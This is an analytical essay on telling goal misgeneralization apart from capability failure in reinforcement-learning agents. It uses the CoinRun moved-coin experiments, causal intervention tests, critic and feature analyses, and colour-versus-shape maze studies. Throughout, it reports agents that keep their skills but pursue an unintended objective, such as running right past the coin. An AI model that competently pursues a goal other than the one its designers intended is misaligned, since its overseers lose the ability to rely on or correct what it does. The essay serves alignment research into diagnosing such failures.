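# Intervention, invariance and parsimony as tests of whether an AI system failed in its goal or in its capability

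## Why one failure can be described as a wrong goal or a wrong belief

Once deployed, an AI system will usually meet situations outside the range it was trained on, and it may do badly in them. Researchers in AI safety distinguish two kinds of failure. In a *goal failure*, which the literature mostly calls goal misgeneralization, the system keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them for something other than the goal its designers intended. In a *capability failure*, it lacks a skill, a perception or a true belief that the new situation calls for. Although clear enough in the abstract, the distinction is often hard to apply to a particular failure, because an observer can give a second account of the same behaviour, a *redescription*, that reverses the verdict. Researchers have proposed several criteria for choosing between the accounts, and much of the dispute concerns a simple video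 game.

### The moved coin

In CoinRun, a two-dimensional game from OpenAI, a character starts at the left of a level, jumps over obstacles, dodges enemies and collects a single coin. A program generates the levels, so a player cannot rely on memorised moves. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 of these levels by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical *reward* and shifts towards the actions that earned more of it. Agents received a reward of 10 for touching the coin, which ended the level, and nothing for anything else. The training produced a *policy*, the rule an agent uses to turn what it observes into actions. This policy was a neural network with no memory, which chose each action only from the pixels of the current frame.

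In every training level, the coin sat at the far right, next to a wall. In the test levels, the researchers put it at a random spot the agent could reach. The agent still cleared the obstacles and avoided the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The agent picked up some coins by running into them, so its raw score overstates how well it pursued them. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) also repeated the experiment and then made the coin invisible, which hardly changed the agent's reward. Seeing the coin may influence where the agent goes, but not much. The result has become the standard example of goal failure, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses it.

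### What the definitions require

Langosco and colleagues say goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a new environment gets low reward because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". They call the training reward, *R*, the intended objective, and the different reward, *R′*, the *behavioural objective*, meaning the reward function the agent appears to be optimising, judging from what it does. They also give a formal version, which compares how well goal-directed and goal-free explanations fit the agent's path. In CoinRun, *R* rewards getting the coin and *R′* rewards something like getting to the right. If the agent dies or gets stuck, and so reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level, that counts as a capability failure.

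Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that would also cover systems trained without reinforcement learning. Their definition has three conditions. In the test situation, the system must be capable of the intended task, its behaviour must not be consistent with the intended goal, and its behaviour must be consistent with some other goal. Behaviour is consistent with a goal if the system performs the corresponding task well without further tuning. The system need not represent the goal internally or desire it, and the same behaviour may be consistent with several goals. The capability condition is new. A system is capable of a task if someone could tune it to do the task well, for instance with a little further training, and could do so quickly compared with learning it from scratch. Shah and colleagues call this account of capability provisional.

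Both definitions allow for the fact that training may leave the goal open. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two objectives if they have the same set of optimal policies in every training situation. For example, training is ambiguous between "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" if the coin is always at the right-hand end. The paper proves that if two such objectives differ greatly outside training, and the training method may return any agent that is optimal in training, then it may return one that optimises the wrong objective in new situations.

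### Four readings of one run

At least four accounts fit an agent that runs past the coin to the end of the level.

| Reading | Goal attributed | What has gone wrong | Natural verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | Reach the end wall | The goal | Goal failure |
| Rightward | Keep moving right | The goal | Goal failure |
| Coin | Get the coin | The belief that coins are always at the far right | Capability failure |
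| Reflex | None | A rule of response that only suited the training levels | Disputed |

People explain one another's actions by combining a desire with a belief, and, as with machines, different combinations can explain the same action. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, Jay wants to avoid Sally and has heard that she will be at a party, so we expect him to act accordingly. He might therefore stay at home. But he might also do so if he longed to see her and believed she was not coming, so we cannot tell from his absence alone which explanation is correct.

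The wall and rightward readings differ only over which wrong goal the agent has. Langosco and colleagues admit that other objectives might explain what they saw. For their purposes, it was enough that one plausible wrong objective existed, but they then separated these two readings by letting the agent pass through the end wall.

Reading the agent as wanting the coin changes the verdict from a goal failure to a capability failure, but this reading needs a further assumption. An agent that wanted the coin and merely expected it at the far right should take a coin it met on the way. To run past, it must also fail to see the coin or fail to recognise it as one. Langosco and colleagues raise this possibility when they introduce the example, writing that the agent "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere". Not recognising an object is a failure of perception, which is normally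 described as a capability failure. In the slides of a talk on the same work, Langosco and colleagues illustrate capability failure in CoinRun with an agent whose view of the screen they had corrupted by changing the contrast. Perception may be going wrong in both cases, but the moved coin is classed as a goal failure because the agent goes on playing well.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a CoinRun agent in the usual way, then trained a second program, on levels with moved coins, to decide when an expert should take over from the agent. When the second program worked from the screen image, it called the expert 11.4% of the time with the coin present and never with the coin absent. When it had only the agent's internal features, it called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it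 absent, and it seemed to respond to ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal features do not capture the coin's existence. This is awkward for the coin reading because, although it explains why the agent runs past the coin, it is odd to say that an agent wants something it does not represent at all.

Trinh and colleagues also report an observation that could support the opposite view. The agent was most often uncertain about which action to take when it reached the right-hand wall, and they write that one possible interpretation is that it realises there that there is no coin. This interpretation is hard to reconcile with their own conclusion about the internal features, and a more mundane explanation is possible. Touching the coin ended every successful training level, so the agent had little practice at standing by the end wall with the game still running.

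The agent's behaviour at the wall doesn't refute the coin reading either. In *CoinRun*, the agent jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lies in view behind the agent. A person who had expected a coin at the wall and found none would turn round, but Langosco and colleagues' policy has no memory, so it has no record of having already looked there. Its failure to turn back could come from indifference to coins or from the lack of memory.

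On the reflex reading, the agent has no goal to get wrong. It has a rule such as "go right, and jump when something is in the way", which happened to collect coins in training. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) calls a system a *device* when an observer describes it directly by its input-output rule, without attributing a goal. One of the paper's examples is a thermostat, which can be described about equally simply as a rule (if the temperature is below the setting, start heating) or as an agent (keep the temperature near the setting). Some purely reactive systems are much simpler to describe as agents. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo is purely reactive, but written out as a rule it is an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short. So the fact that the CoinRun agent reacts only to the current frame is not enough to make it a device.

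The definitions separate these readings less well than one would hope. An agent heading for a coin that it wrongly places at the far right *appears* to optimise for the far right, so even on the coin reading its failure counts as a goal failure under the verbal definition of Langosco and colleagues. The extra condition of Shah and colleagues does not clearly help. A little tuning might correct a single false belief about where coins are, in which case the agent was capable of the intended task all along and the failure is again a goal failure. If the agent does not represent the coin internally, tuning would first have to build a coin detector, and whether that is still "quick" depends on where one sets the limit. Shah and colleagues can count the reflex reading as a goal failure because they require no inner goal, whereas Langosco and colleagues require a policy that acts in a goal-directed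 manner.

Friedl and colleagues separate the agent's model of the world from its objective in their mathematics, but they define goal misgeneralisation only in terms of policies. Under their definition, the agent is optimal for the intended objective in training, but in new situations it is optimal for some other objective and does very poorly on the intended one. A false belief that produced the same policies would also fit this definition. Their account of belief also assumes that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. Such an agent cannot fail to recognise a coin in plain view, so the assumption rules out a main part of the coin reading before any evidence is considered.

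### Why the label matters

Even when both descriptions fit a failure, the choice between them matters because they can call for different repairs. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned parts. A transition model predicts the next state of the world from the present state and an action, and a reward model scores the states that the agent expects to reach. A better transition model would probably reduce capability failures. If the reward model is systematically biased, however, a better transition model can make goal failures worse, because the agent pursues the wrong goal more competently. For example, better predictions would fix a CoinRun player that values coins but mispredicts where they are, but would help a player that values the right-hand wall reach the wall sooner.

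The same reasoning makes goal failures look more dangerous than capability failures. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent competently pursuing a wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one poses only the risk of accidents. *2-D Robustness*, a 2019 note that gave an early statement of the distinction, concludes that we might prefer some systems to be totally confused in new situations than to pursue the wrong goal competently. A commenter on the note adds that capability failures may diminish as systems grow while goal failures may get worse, so how we classify a failure matters for deciding which research is urgent.

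This argument is sound for the agent that Ngo and colleagues describe, but it does not apply to every agent. Their agent has separate parts for prediction and value, so an engineer can improve one without changing the other. The CoinRun agent was not built with such parts. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and one can describe this as teaching new agents to value the coin or as teaching them where coins may be. Even when the parts are separate, a change to one can affect both kinds of failure. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with agents that propose targets to themselves and estimate whether they can reach them. Correcting these agents' false beliefs about which targets are feasible reduces both kinds of failure, because the agents use those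 beliefs both to choose targets and to carry out plans.

A capability failure can also be redescribed as a wrong goal. Another example in the discussion of *2-D Robustness* is a robot that searches badly for a good path and scores poorly on the reward it was given. This looks like a capability failure, but an observer who assumes the search was perfect will infer a different reward, one for which the bad path was the best available, and will report a wrong goal. The commenter who raises this case thinks such a redescription goes too far in practice, since people can often tell incompetence from bad intent by experiments such as further tuning.

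Researchers now routinely apply these labels, but not in the same way. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents know when to ask for help, used a language model to sort more than 3,600 failed runs. It classes pursuit of the wrong objective as "alignment" and reasoning from wrong beliefs as "logic". *ConflictBench* (2026) has a judge read an AI system's stated reasoning and attribute each failed task either to insufficient capability or to a failure of values. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent that gets stuck when the goal or the lava in its small world moves. It presents this as goal misgeneralization, although Langosco and colleagues count getting stuck as a capability failure. The agent's policy is a decision tree that anyone can read in full, so the disagreement cannot come from a hidden mechanism.

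Other work tries to justify attributing a failure to a wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks that low-scoring agents still perform well where the intended and substitute goals coincide, and still collect the substitute's reward where the goals diverge. This rules out an agent that has simply broken down, but not one that acts competently on a false belief. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits a system's errors into a consistent part and a random part and interprets the consistent part as pursuit of a wrong goal, but a stable false belief would also produce consistent errors. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) states that there is "no established methodology for reliably attributing goals to agentic systems".

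### Three criteria and the observer

The *intervention test* is to change one feature of the situation or the agent and see which description predicted the response. The *invariance requirement* is that one attributed goal must explain the agent's behaviour in every environment of a stated class. The *parsimony requirement* is to prefer the pair of goal and belief with the shortest description among those that fit the behaviour.

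*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) describes a simple intervention, putting the coin directly in front of the agent. The standard CoinRun agent still heads for the end of the level, so getting the coin was not by itself a sufficient reason for its policy. An agent trained with coins in many places stops travelling to the end. The result is evidence against the idea that the standard agent seeks coins and can recognise them anywhere, but it does not rule out that the agent seeks coins and failed to recognise this one.

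How far such replies can go is a question of *observer relativity*, which means that a verdict depends on choices made by the person describing the system as well as on facts about the system. Orseau and colleagues use "observer-relative" more narrowly, for the question of whether something is an agent or a device, since the answer depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently the observer can apply each kind of explanation. In CoinRun the observer also decides whether failing to recognise a moved coin counts as a missing skill, how much tuning is "quick", and which levels the attributed goal has to cover. Shah and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They write that a system has no unique "revealed objective", meaning no single objective that best describes what it does, because goals in their sense depend on the environment.

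## What an intervention test is and what it requires

Putting the coin directly in front of the agent changes one feature of a level and is meant to leave the rest unchanged. In the study of causation, this is called an *intervention*. In practice, a change to a game level can easily fail to isolate one feature.

### Changing one thing and nothing else

Falling air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and also brings storms, so low readings and storms go together. But pushing the needle down by hand does not bring a storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses barometers to show why causal claims need more than correlation, and then gives the computer scientist Judea Pearl's definition of an intervention. An intervention on a variable replaces the mechanism that normally sets its value with a new one and leaves every other mechanism unchanged.

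The CoinRun training levels pose the same problem as the barometer. The coin is always beside the end wall, so watching the agent play these levels could never show whether its behavior depended on the coin or the wall. Placing the coin elsewhere removes the correlation between them.

The philosopher James Woodward defines an intervention on a variable with respect to a particular outcome. If the variable is the coin's position and the outcome is the agent's path, Woodward's four conditions come to this:

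1. The intervention alone fixes the coin's position, and the rule that placed it in training no longer has any influence.
2. The intervention does not affect the path by any route that bypasses the coin's position.
3. Nothing that causes the intervention affects the path by such a route either. If researchers moved coins only in levels with wide ledges, the ledges might explain a change in the path.
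4. Other causes of the path, such as enemies and terrain, keep their values.

The second condition causes the most trouble in practice. Suppose a drug has no effect on an illness, but patients recover faster because they know they are receiving treatment. Giving the drug speeds their recovery, though not through anything the drug does.

A *soft* intervention changes how a variable's value comes about without fixing that value, for example by giving people random sums of money on top of their other income.

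### The mouse on the ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses interventions to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

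In their worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can choose to go left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and the left-hand square with probability 0.1. The mouse scores 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise.

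A mouse that chooses right can get the cheese by moving right and finding it there, or by slipping left and finding it there. Its chance of success is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, compared with 0.70 if it chooses right, so it should go right. If we then lower the probability that the cheese is on the right from 0.9 to 0.1, and the mouse learns of the change, the two chances swap and a mouse that wants cheese goes left.

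Changing the ice so that the mouse usually slips would also reverse its choice. But if someone made both changes at once, going right would again succeed with probability 0.70, and the mouse would go right as before. An observer might then conclude that neither the ice nor the cheese mattered to the mouse, which is a good reason to change one thing at a time.

The mouse responds to the ice as well as to the cheese, so a response alone does not show what its goal is. To separate goals from means, Kenton and colleagues consider a case where the mouse's chance of getting cheese no longer depends on where it ends up. A mouse that wants only cheese then stops adapting to changes in the ice, because its position no longer helps it get cheese, while a mouse that valued the right-hand square for its own sake would keep adapting.

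The dispute over whether the CoinRun agent seeks the end wall or the coin has the same form. Moving the coin breaks the link between the coin and the wall, and the agent still heads for the wall. If the agent knew that the link was broken, its behavior would be strong evidence that it was not seeking the coin.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct goals, but the proof assumes that agents choose the best available policy under every change the experimenter makes, and so that they know about the change. If the cheese moves and the mouse does not know, it still goes right, now gets the cheese only 30% of the time, and looks like a mouse that does not care about cheese. The assumption excludes this kind of ignorance, which is what the CoinRun agent has under the coin reading.

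*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) works in the other direction, taking the agent's goal as known and inferring its model of the world. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) illustrates the method with an agent that chooses between two treatments, where a hidden variable determines which one works. An experimenter sets the variable to 1 with some probability, tells the agent the probability, and raises it until the agent switches treatments. Because the agent is known to want a cure, the experimenter can infer from the switching point how effective it believes the treatments are.

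Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent does well enough under a large family of such changes, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of its environment from its policies. Their theorem covers only decisions that do not alter the parts of the environment that determine the score, so it does not apply to a game like CoinRun, where every step changes what comes next.

An observer can thus work out an agent's goal by assuming that the agent is well informed, or its beliefs by assuming a goal. In the dispute over the coin, both the goal and the beliefs are in question. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, behaviour alone cannot determine both, even in principle.

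### What the agent can know about the change

The timing of an intervention is therefore important. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) distinguishes *pre-policy* interventions, made before an agent settles on its policy, from *post-policy* interventions, made after. An agent can adapt its policy to a pre-policy intervention, but after a post-policy intervention it acts on the policy it already has, even if that policy no longer makes sense.

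Kenton and colleagues illustrate the difference by putting the mouse on the ice repeatedly and letting it learn only from earlier rounds. If the experimenter changes the odds of finding cheese on the right for every round, the mouse can learn the new odds and adapt. This is a pre-policy change. If the experimenter waits until the mouse has finished learning and then moves the cheese in a single round, the mouse cannot respond.

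The moved coin is a post-policy change, since it comes after training has ended. Unlike the cheese, the coin is on the screen, where the policy can respond to it. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the distinction to cases where each agent bases its decisions only on the interventions visible to it. It is unclear what "visible" means for CoinRun, because the coin's pixels reach the network but, on the coin reading, the network does not recognise them as a coin.

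Training with coins in varied places would instead be a pre-policy change. It would give the agent a chance to learn, but it would produce a different policy. That policy's behaviour would provide some evidence about the training process but little about the original policy's goal.

### Predictions for the CoinRun agent

After training, an experimenter could change the test levels in three ways. The first makes the coin *salient*, or harder to overlook, for instance by brightening it. The second leaves the end wall on the screen but lets the agent pass through it. The third puts the coin behind the agent's starting point. The four readings predict different results for these changes, though not always.

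| Reading | Salient coin | Passable end wall | Coin behind the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | Runs to the wall as before | Stays near the wall | Runs right |
| Rightward | Runs right as before | Carries on past the wall | Runs right |
| Coin | Takes the coin if it now recognises it; otherwise runs right | Stays near the wall if it expects coins beside walls; carries on if it expects them as far right as possible | Turns back if it recognises the coin; otherwise runs right |
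| Reflex | Runs right as before | Carries on past the wall | Runs right |

Making the coin salient separates the coin reading from the other three only if the agent responds. Turning aside to take the coin would be evidence against the wall, rightward and reflex readings. If the agent runs past, a defender of the coin reading can reply that it still did not recognise the coin.

The passable wall separates the wall reading from the rightward and reflex readings. In training, being beside the wall was the same as being as far right as possible, but once the wall no longer stops the agent, it can go farther right by moving past the wall. This intervention tests the coin reading only if someone specifies what the agent believes about where coins are.

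Putting the coin behind the start distinguishes between the same interpretations as making it salient. It also prevents an agent that runs right from touching the coin by accident, as it may well do when the coin lies on its route. However, CoinRun levels begin at the left-hand edge, so researchers would have to add ground behind the start, and the agent has never seen a level like that.

Suppose the agent runs past the bright coin, continues through the wall and runs away from the coin behind it. These results would count heavily against the wall reading. The rightward and reflex readings would both still fit, and no result of these three tests could separate them because their predictions are the same in every column. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises the original experiment as showing that agents "learned directional preferences rather than coin-seeking objectives". Even if all three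 tests gave the results described here, "preferences" would be a stronger word than the evidence supports.

A version of the coin reading would also survive. In this version, the agent wants coins, expects them as far right as possible and cannot recognise them anywhere else. It makes the same predictions as the rightward reading but needs two extra assumptions. That added complexity may be a good reason to reject it, but the interventions would not have refuted it.

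If the agent instead stayed near the passable wall, its behavior would fit both the wall reading and the version of the coin reading on which coins are always beside walls. Langosco and colleagues ran a test of this kind, but any result would fit some version of the coin reading.

Kenton and colleagues' definition suggests a fourth test, which could in principle distinguish the rightward reading from the reflex reading. The test swaps the controls, so that the action that used to move the character right now moves it left. An agent that wants to go right and knows about the swap will choose the other action, while a reflex will produce the same action as before. The CoinRun policy has no memory, so it can't keep a record of what its last action did. It would probably fail the test even if wanting to go right were the best description of it.

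### Informing the agent without attracting it

All these predictions assume that the change only gives the agent information, an assumption that is easy to break. Letting a mouse smell the cheese tells it where the cheese is, but may also make it hungry. A flashing coin may be easier to recognise, but an agent might also run towards anything that flashes. If it did, the researcher would see it go to the coin and might wrongly conclude that coins had been its goal all along. As in the drug trial, the intervention would have affected the outcome by a route that bypasses the variable under test.

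Drug trials deal with this by giving some patients a dummy pill. Similarly, the researcher can put a flashing crate where the flashing coin was. If the agent goes to the crate too, the flashing attracts it, and the result is little evidence that it seeks coins. If it goes only to the coin, the result supports the view that it seeks coins. A new colour or a flash might also repel the agent, or make the coin look like one of the enemies it has learned to avoid.

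A cleaner test would change the agent's belief directly and leave its desires alone. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) does this with simulated agents. It trains a model to take the first part of an agent's route, estimate the agent's beliefs and desires separately, and use those estimates to predict where the agent is going. One edit to the beliefs marks the agent's present goal as closed and alternatives of the same category as open, and the model then predicts a new goal. Independently, the simulator puts its own agent into the same edited state and draws the goal that this agent would actually pursue. The paper measures how often the two goals agree and compares this with the agreement for shuffled goals.

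Such a check is possible because the simulator stores beliefs and desires as separate quantities, so there is a right answer to what the agent would do if only its beliefs changed. Pearl's definition requires mechanisms that one can change separately, and nobody has shown that wanting coins and expecting coins are such mechanisms in the CoinRun network.

### Whether the variable is well defined

Even a change that only informs the agent can be ambiguous. Spirtes and Scheines (2004) give a made-up medical example in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. Researchers find that high total cholesterol goes with heart disease and recommend cholesterol-lowering diets. But total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which in the example tends to cause heart disease, and HDL, which tends to prevent it.

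Suppose a doctor sets a patient's total cholesterol to "medium". The doctor can do so with high HDL and low LDL, which gives a 0.1 probability of heart disease, or with low HDL and high LDL, which gives 0.8. On Spirtes and Scheines's figures, the rate in the whole population is about 0.48, so setting cholesterol to medium has no single effect and can make a patient much safer or much less safe.

An experiment alone does not reveal the problem. A randomised trial of one drug would give one of the possible answers, and its data would not show that another drug might have given the opposite answer. Spirtes and Scheines think it is better to report the whole range of effects, or to say that the effect cannot be determined.

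The ambiguity is sometimes harmless. In their second example, both ways of reaching medium cholesterol give a probability of heart disease of 0.3, so the doctor's choice between them doesn't affect that risk. The choice does affect the risk of another disease in the example, which depends on HDL alone. The same manipulation can therefore have a definite effect on one outcome and an indefinite effect on another.

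"Make the coin salient" is ambiguous in the same way as "set total cholesterol to medium". A researcher could enlarge the coin, brighten it, make it flash or clear away the scenery around it. An enlarged coin might trigger the agent's rule for jumping over obstacles, and a brightened one might no longer match whatever the network learned to treat as a coin. Trying several methods is a sensible precaution. The ambiguity is harmless for this purpose if they all produce the same path, but if the paths differ, "salience" was the wrong variable.

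The other two tests have the same difficulty. "Let the agent pass through the wall" could mean that the wall is still on the screen but no longer solid, or that there is no wall at all. If there is no wall to see, the wall reading makes no clear prediction. Moving the coin also makes two changes, putting a coin in a new place and leaving the end wall without one. Adding a second coin elsewhere, with the original still by the wall, would make only the first change.

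Kenton and colleagues advise that it should be fully clear how to measure a variable and how to intervene on it. They add that the choice of variables affects what their procedure labels a goal. It is clear how to measure and change the coin's position, but much less clear how to do so for "the agent's goal" when the agent is a trained network. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a variable "animal" with the values lizard, kitten and raven. One can write the variable down, but nobody has a coherent idea of what it would be to turn a given raven into a kitten. Changing a network's goal while keeping its beliefs may be more feasible, but someone would have to say what the change consists of before a test could use it.

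### Policies that no longer learn

Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a trained policy that has stopped learning is in general not an agent, a surprising consequence that they accept. They compare such a policy with a thermostat. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat operates as before, and because it does not adapt, it is not an agent. Levine describes a similar case in which each drop in temperature makes the thermostat run the heater more, which lowers the temperature further.

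However, the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. Most policies it produces would change only if someone retrained them, so they count the policy and its training process together as the agent. They regard this as an insight because simple systems often owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever created them.

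Under this definition, the finished CoinRun policy is not an agent and has no goal, so it cannot have the wrong one. In effect, the definition supports the reflex reading whether or not anyone moves the coin. The training process does adapt, since different coin positions in training lead to different policies. It adapts to the reward for touching the coin, which is the intended goal. Neither the policy nor the training process therefore competently pursues a wrong goal. Classifying the moved-coin case as a goal failure requires a weaker notion of a goal, such as the behavioural objective of Langosco and colleagues.

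*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) also excludes thermostats, because they cannot adapt when the relationship between actions and outcomes changes. But *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that we must agree which changes in behaviour count as adaptation before we can say whether a system is adaptive. A thermostat does respond to temperature, and the CoinRun agent does jump when an obstacle appears, but Kenton and colleagues count only responses to a change in what the system's actions bring about. That choice is reasonable because it separates acting to get a result from reacting to a cue, but other choices are possible.

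The consequence also does not apply to every policy with fixed parameters. Richens and Everitt consider policies that receive a description of the change as an extra input and adapt without retraining. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment with side effects. The doctor cannot experiment on them to find out what is different, but knows about the treatment and adjusts. A network could do the same if its input described the change or allowed it to infer the change. The CoinRun policy receives only a single frame of the game, so it can get information about a change only if the change is drawn on the screen.

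## Intervention experiments on game-playing agents

Most intervention experiments on game-playing agents date from 2020 to 2023. They used small networks that pick each move from the image on the screen and are far simpler than current AI systems. Researchers changed the game, edited the network, or trained new agents on altered levels.

### The passable wall and the critic

Langosco and colleagues let their CoinRun agent pass through the end wall. All 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. This result strongly favours "move right" over "reach the wall" as a description of the agent's goal.

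However, both of those are wrong goals. As the predictions for this test implied, the result also fits the reflex reading, and it fits the coin reading if the agent expects coins to be as far right as possible. Repeating the test would not distinguish these descriptions, because they all predict the same result.

The training method gives the network two outputs. The *actor* is the policy, which picks the moves, and the *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and having a coin in view made no discernible difference. In a typical run through the passable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall. The researchers conclude that the actor and the critic learned different wrong goals,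 with the actor learning to move right and the critic learning to value reaching the wall.

It is more natural to call the critic's mistake a wrong belief than a wrong goal. Touching the coin was the only source of reward, so the critic's estimate is in effect a forecast of whether the agent will soon get the coin, and a high forecast beside a wall with no coin is false. But jbkjr and Langosco (2021) point out in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, an earlier account of the same project, that the agent does not use the estimate directly to choose its actions. The critic's false forecast therefore need not be a belief the agent acts on.

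The coin had no effect on the critic, which counts against the view that the agent's goal was the coin. The agent might fail to recognise coins in unfamiliar places, but that would not explain why a coin also made no difference in images of the end of the level, where coins had always been. However, reaching the end always brought a reward in training, so the critic's forecast there may already have been too high for a visible coin to add much.

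### Signs that the agent notices the coin

If the agent ignored the coin completely, hiding it would change nothing. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often their agent would run into an invisible coin by accident. The agent missed visible coins somewhat less often than this estimate implies, so seeing the coin seems to have had some effect on where it went. Shah and colleagues found almost no difference when they hid the coin, which is evidence against such an effect. But they averaged over 1,000 episodes, and with that many episodes, sampling noise could easily hide a gap of two or three percentage points.

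In *CoinRun*, the trained agent collected 59.13% of coins and the baseline collected 55.50%, but this difference is not further evidence that the agent notices coins. The baseline is a different player, a simple script that switches at random between moving right, jumping right and pressing right and down together. The trained agent's lead is unlikely to be chance, given 50,000 test levels, but the agent has also learned to avoid monsters and lava, and a player that survives longer crosses more of the level and bumps into more coins. *CoinRun* gives this as a plausible explanation. Langosco and colleagues' baseline is the better control because it keeps the agent's skills the same and changes only whether the coin is visible.

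Even if seeing the coin did affect the agent's behaviour, the failure could still be one of either goal or capability. An agent that wants coins but recognises only a few of them would pick up slightly more coins than expected by chance, and so would an agent that mainly wants to go right and is mildly attracted to coins.

Langosco and jbkjr examined the internal features of a CoinRun agent that Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues had trained for *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). When the coins were moved, this agent also ignored them and ran to the end of the level. In ordinary levels, one of its features clearly picked out coins. In levels with moved coins, the same analysis found several features that responded to coins together with other things, such as buzzsaws or coloured ground, but none that detected coins regardless of their surroundings. The two researchers call these results somewhat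 inconclusive.

In a comment on the post, Jacob Hilton distinguishes two ways a moved coin could lose its influence on the critic. The lower part of the network might respond to it less, or the upper part might give that response less weight. Hilton suspects a mixture of both. Roughly, the first would be a failure to recognise the coin and the second a failure to value it, so one could investigate the dispute between the two readings by measuring each effect. Hilton also notes that the test levels came from a slightly different version of the game, without the grey squares that show the character's speed, so the researchers had changed more than the coin's position.

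The CoinRun experiments by Langosco and colleagues, by Shah and colleagues and in *CoinRun* moved or hid the coin, but none made it easier to recognise. If the agent fetched a brightened coin but not an equally bright crate, the original failure was probably one of perception. If it ran past the brightened coin, its behaviour alone would not show whether its perception or its goal was at fault, so a good test would also record how strongly the network's coin features respond. A response as strong as the one to a coin beside the end wall would be good evidence of a goal failure. A weak response would mean the test had failed to make the coin recognisable.

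### Colour against shape

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n=102), not counting cases where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. If the designer wanted the agent to seek lines, this looks like a goal failure.

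However, the agent may not have seen the line. The game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the network receives it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this made lines invisible about 50% of the time and gems only about 20% of the time. An agent with no preference between the two objects will still take the gem more often if it frequently can't see the line.

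Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore redrew both objects so that they stayed visible, and simplified the maze. This is close to the missing salience test, although they changed other things too. They trained 100 agents, and most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the vanishing lines cannot fully explain the original result.

When a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line. This seems to be because of how screens encode colour. The network receives separate red, green and blue values, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line by its red or its green values, and training does not favour either. An agent that relies on green will find a green line but may have trouble finding a red one, because a pure red line on a black background doesn't show up in the green values.

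The apparent preference for yellow over red may thus be partly an inability to detect red. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this by comparing each agent's choice between a green and a red line with its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. The first choice accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. They describe the outcome as goal misgeneralization, mainly through the choice of colour channel. One could equally call it a perceptual failure, because the agent is looking for its target in the wrong part of the image data.

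More recently, Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite preference in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 maze agents to reach objects with particular colours and shapes, then tested them on 276 pairs of objects. Shape tended to influence the agents' choices more than colour did. The 89% figure should therefore not be generalised to all such networks, since it comes from one set of images.

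Brown and Young also found that the agents' choices were consistent. They fitted a score to each object for each agent. In about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting, the agent more often chose the object with the higher score. This supports calling the choices preferences, since nothing in training required such consistency. But an agent that heads for whichever object it detects most strongly could also produce a consistent ranking.

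### Edits inside the network

Researchers can create a failure whose cause they know by editing a network. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues found the features that their CoinRun agent used to detect certain hazards. They then edited the network's weights by hand to make one version blind to buzzsaws and another blind to enemies moving left. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and counted its failures by cause.

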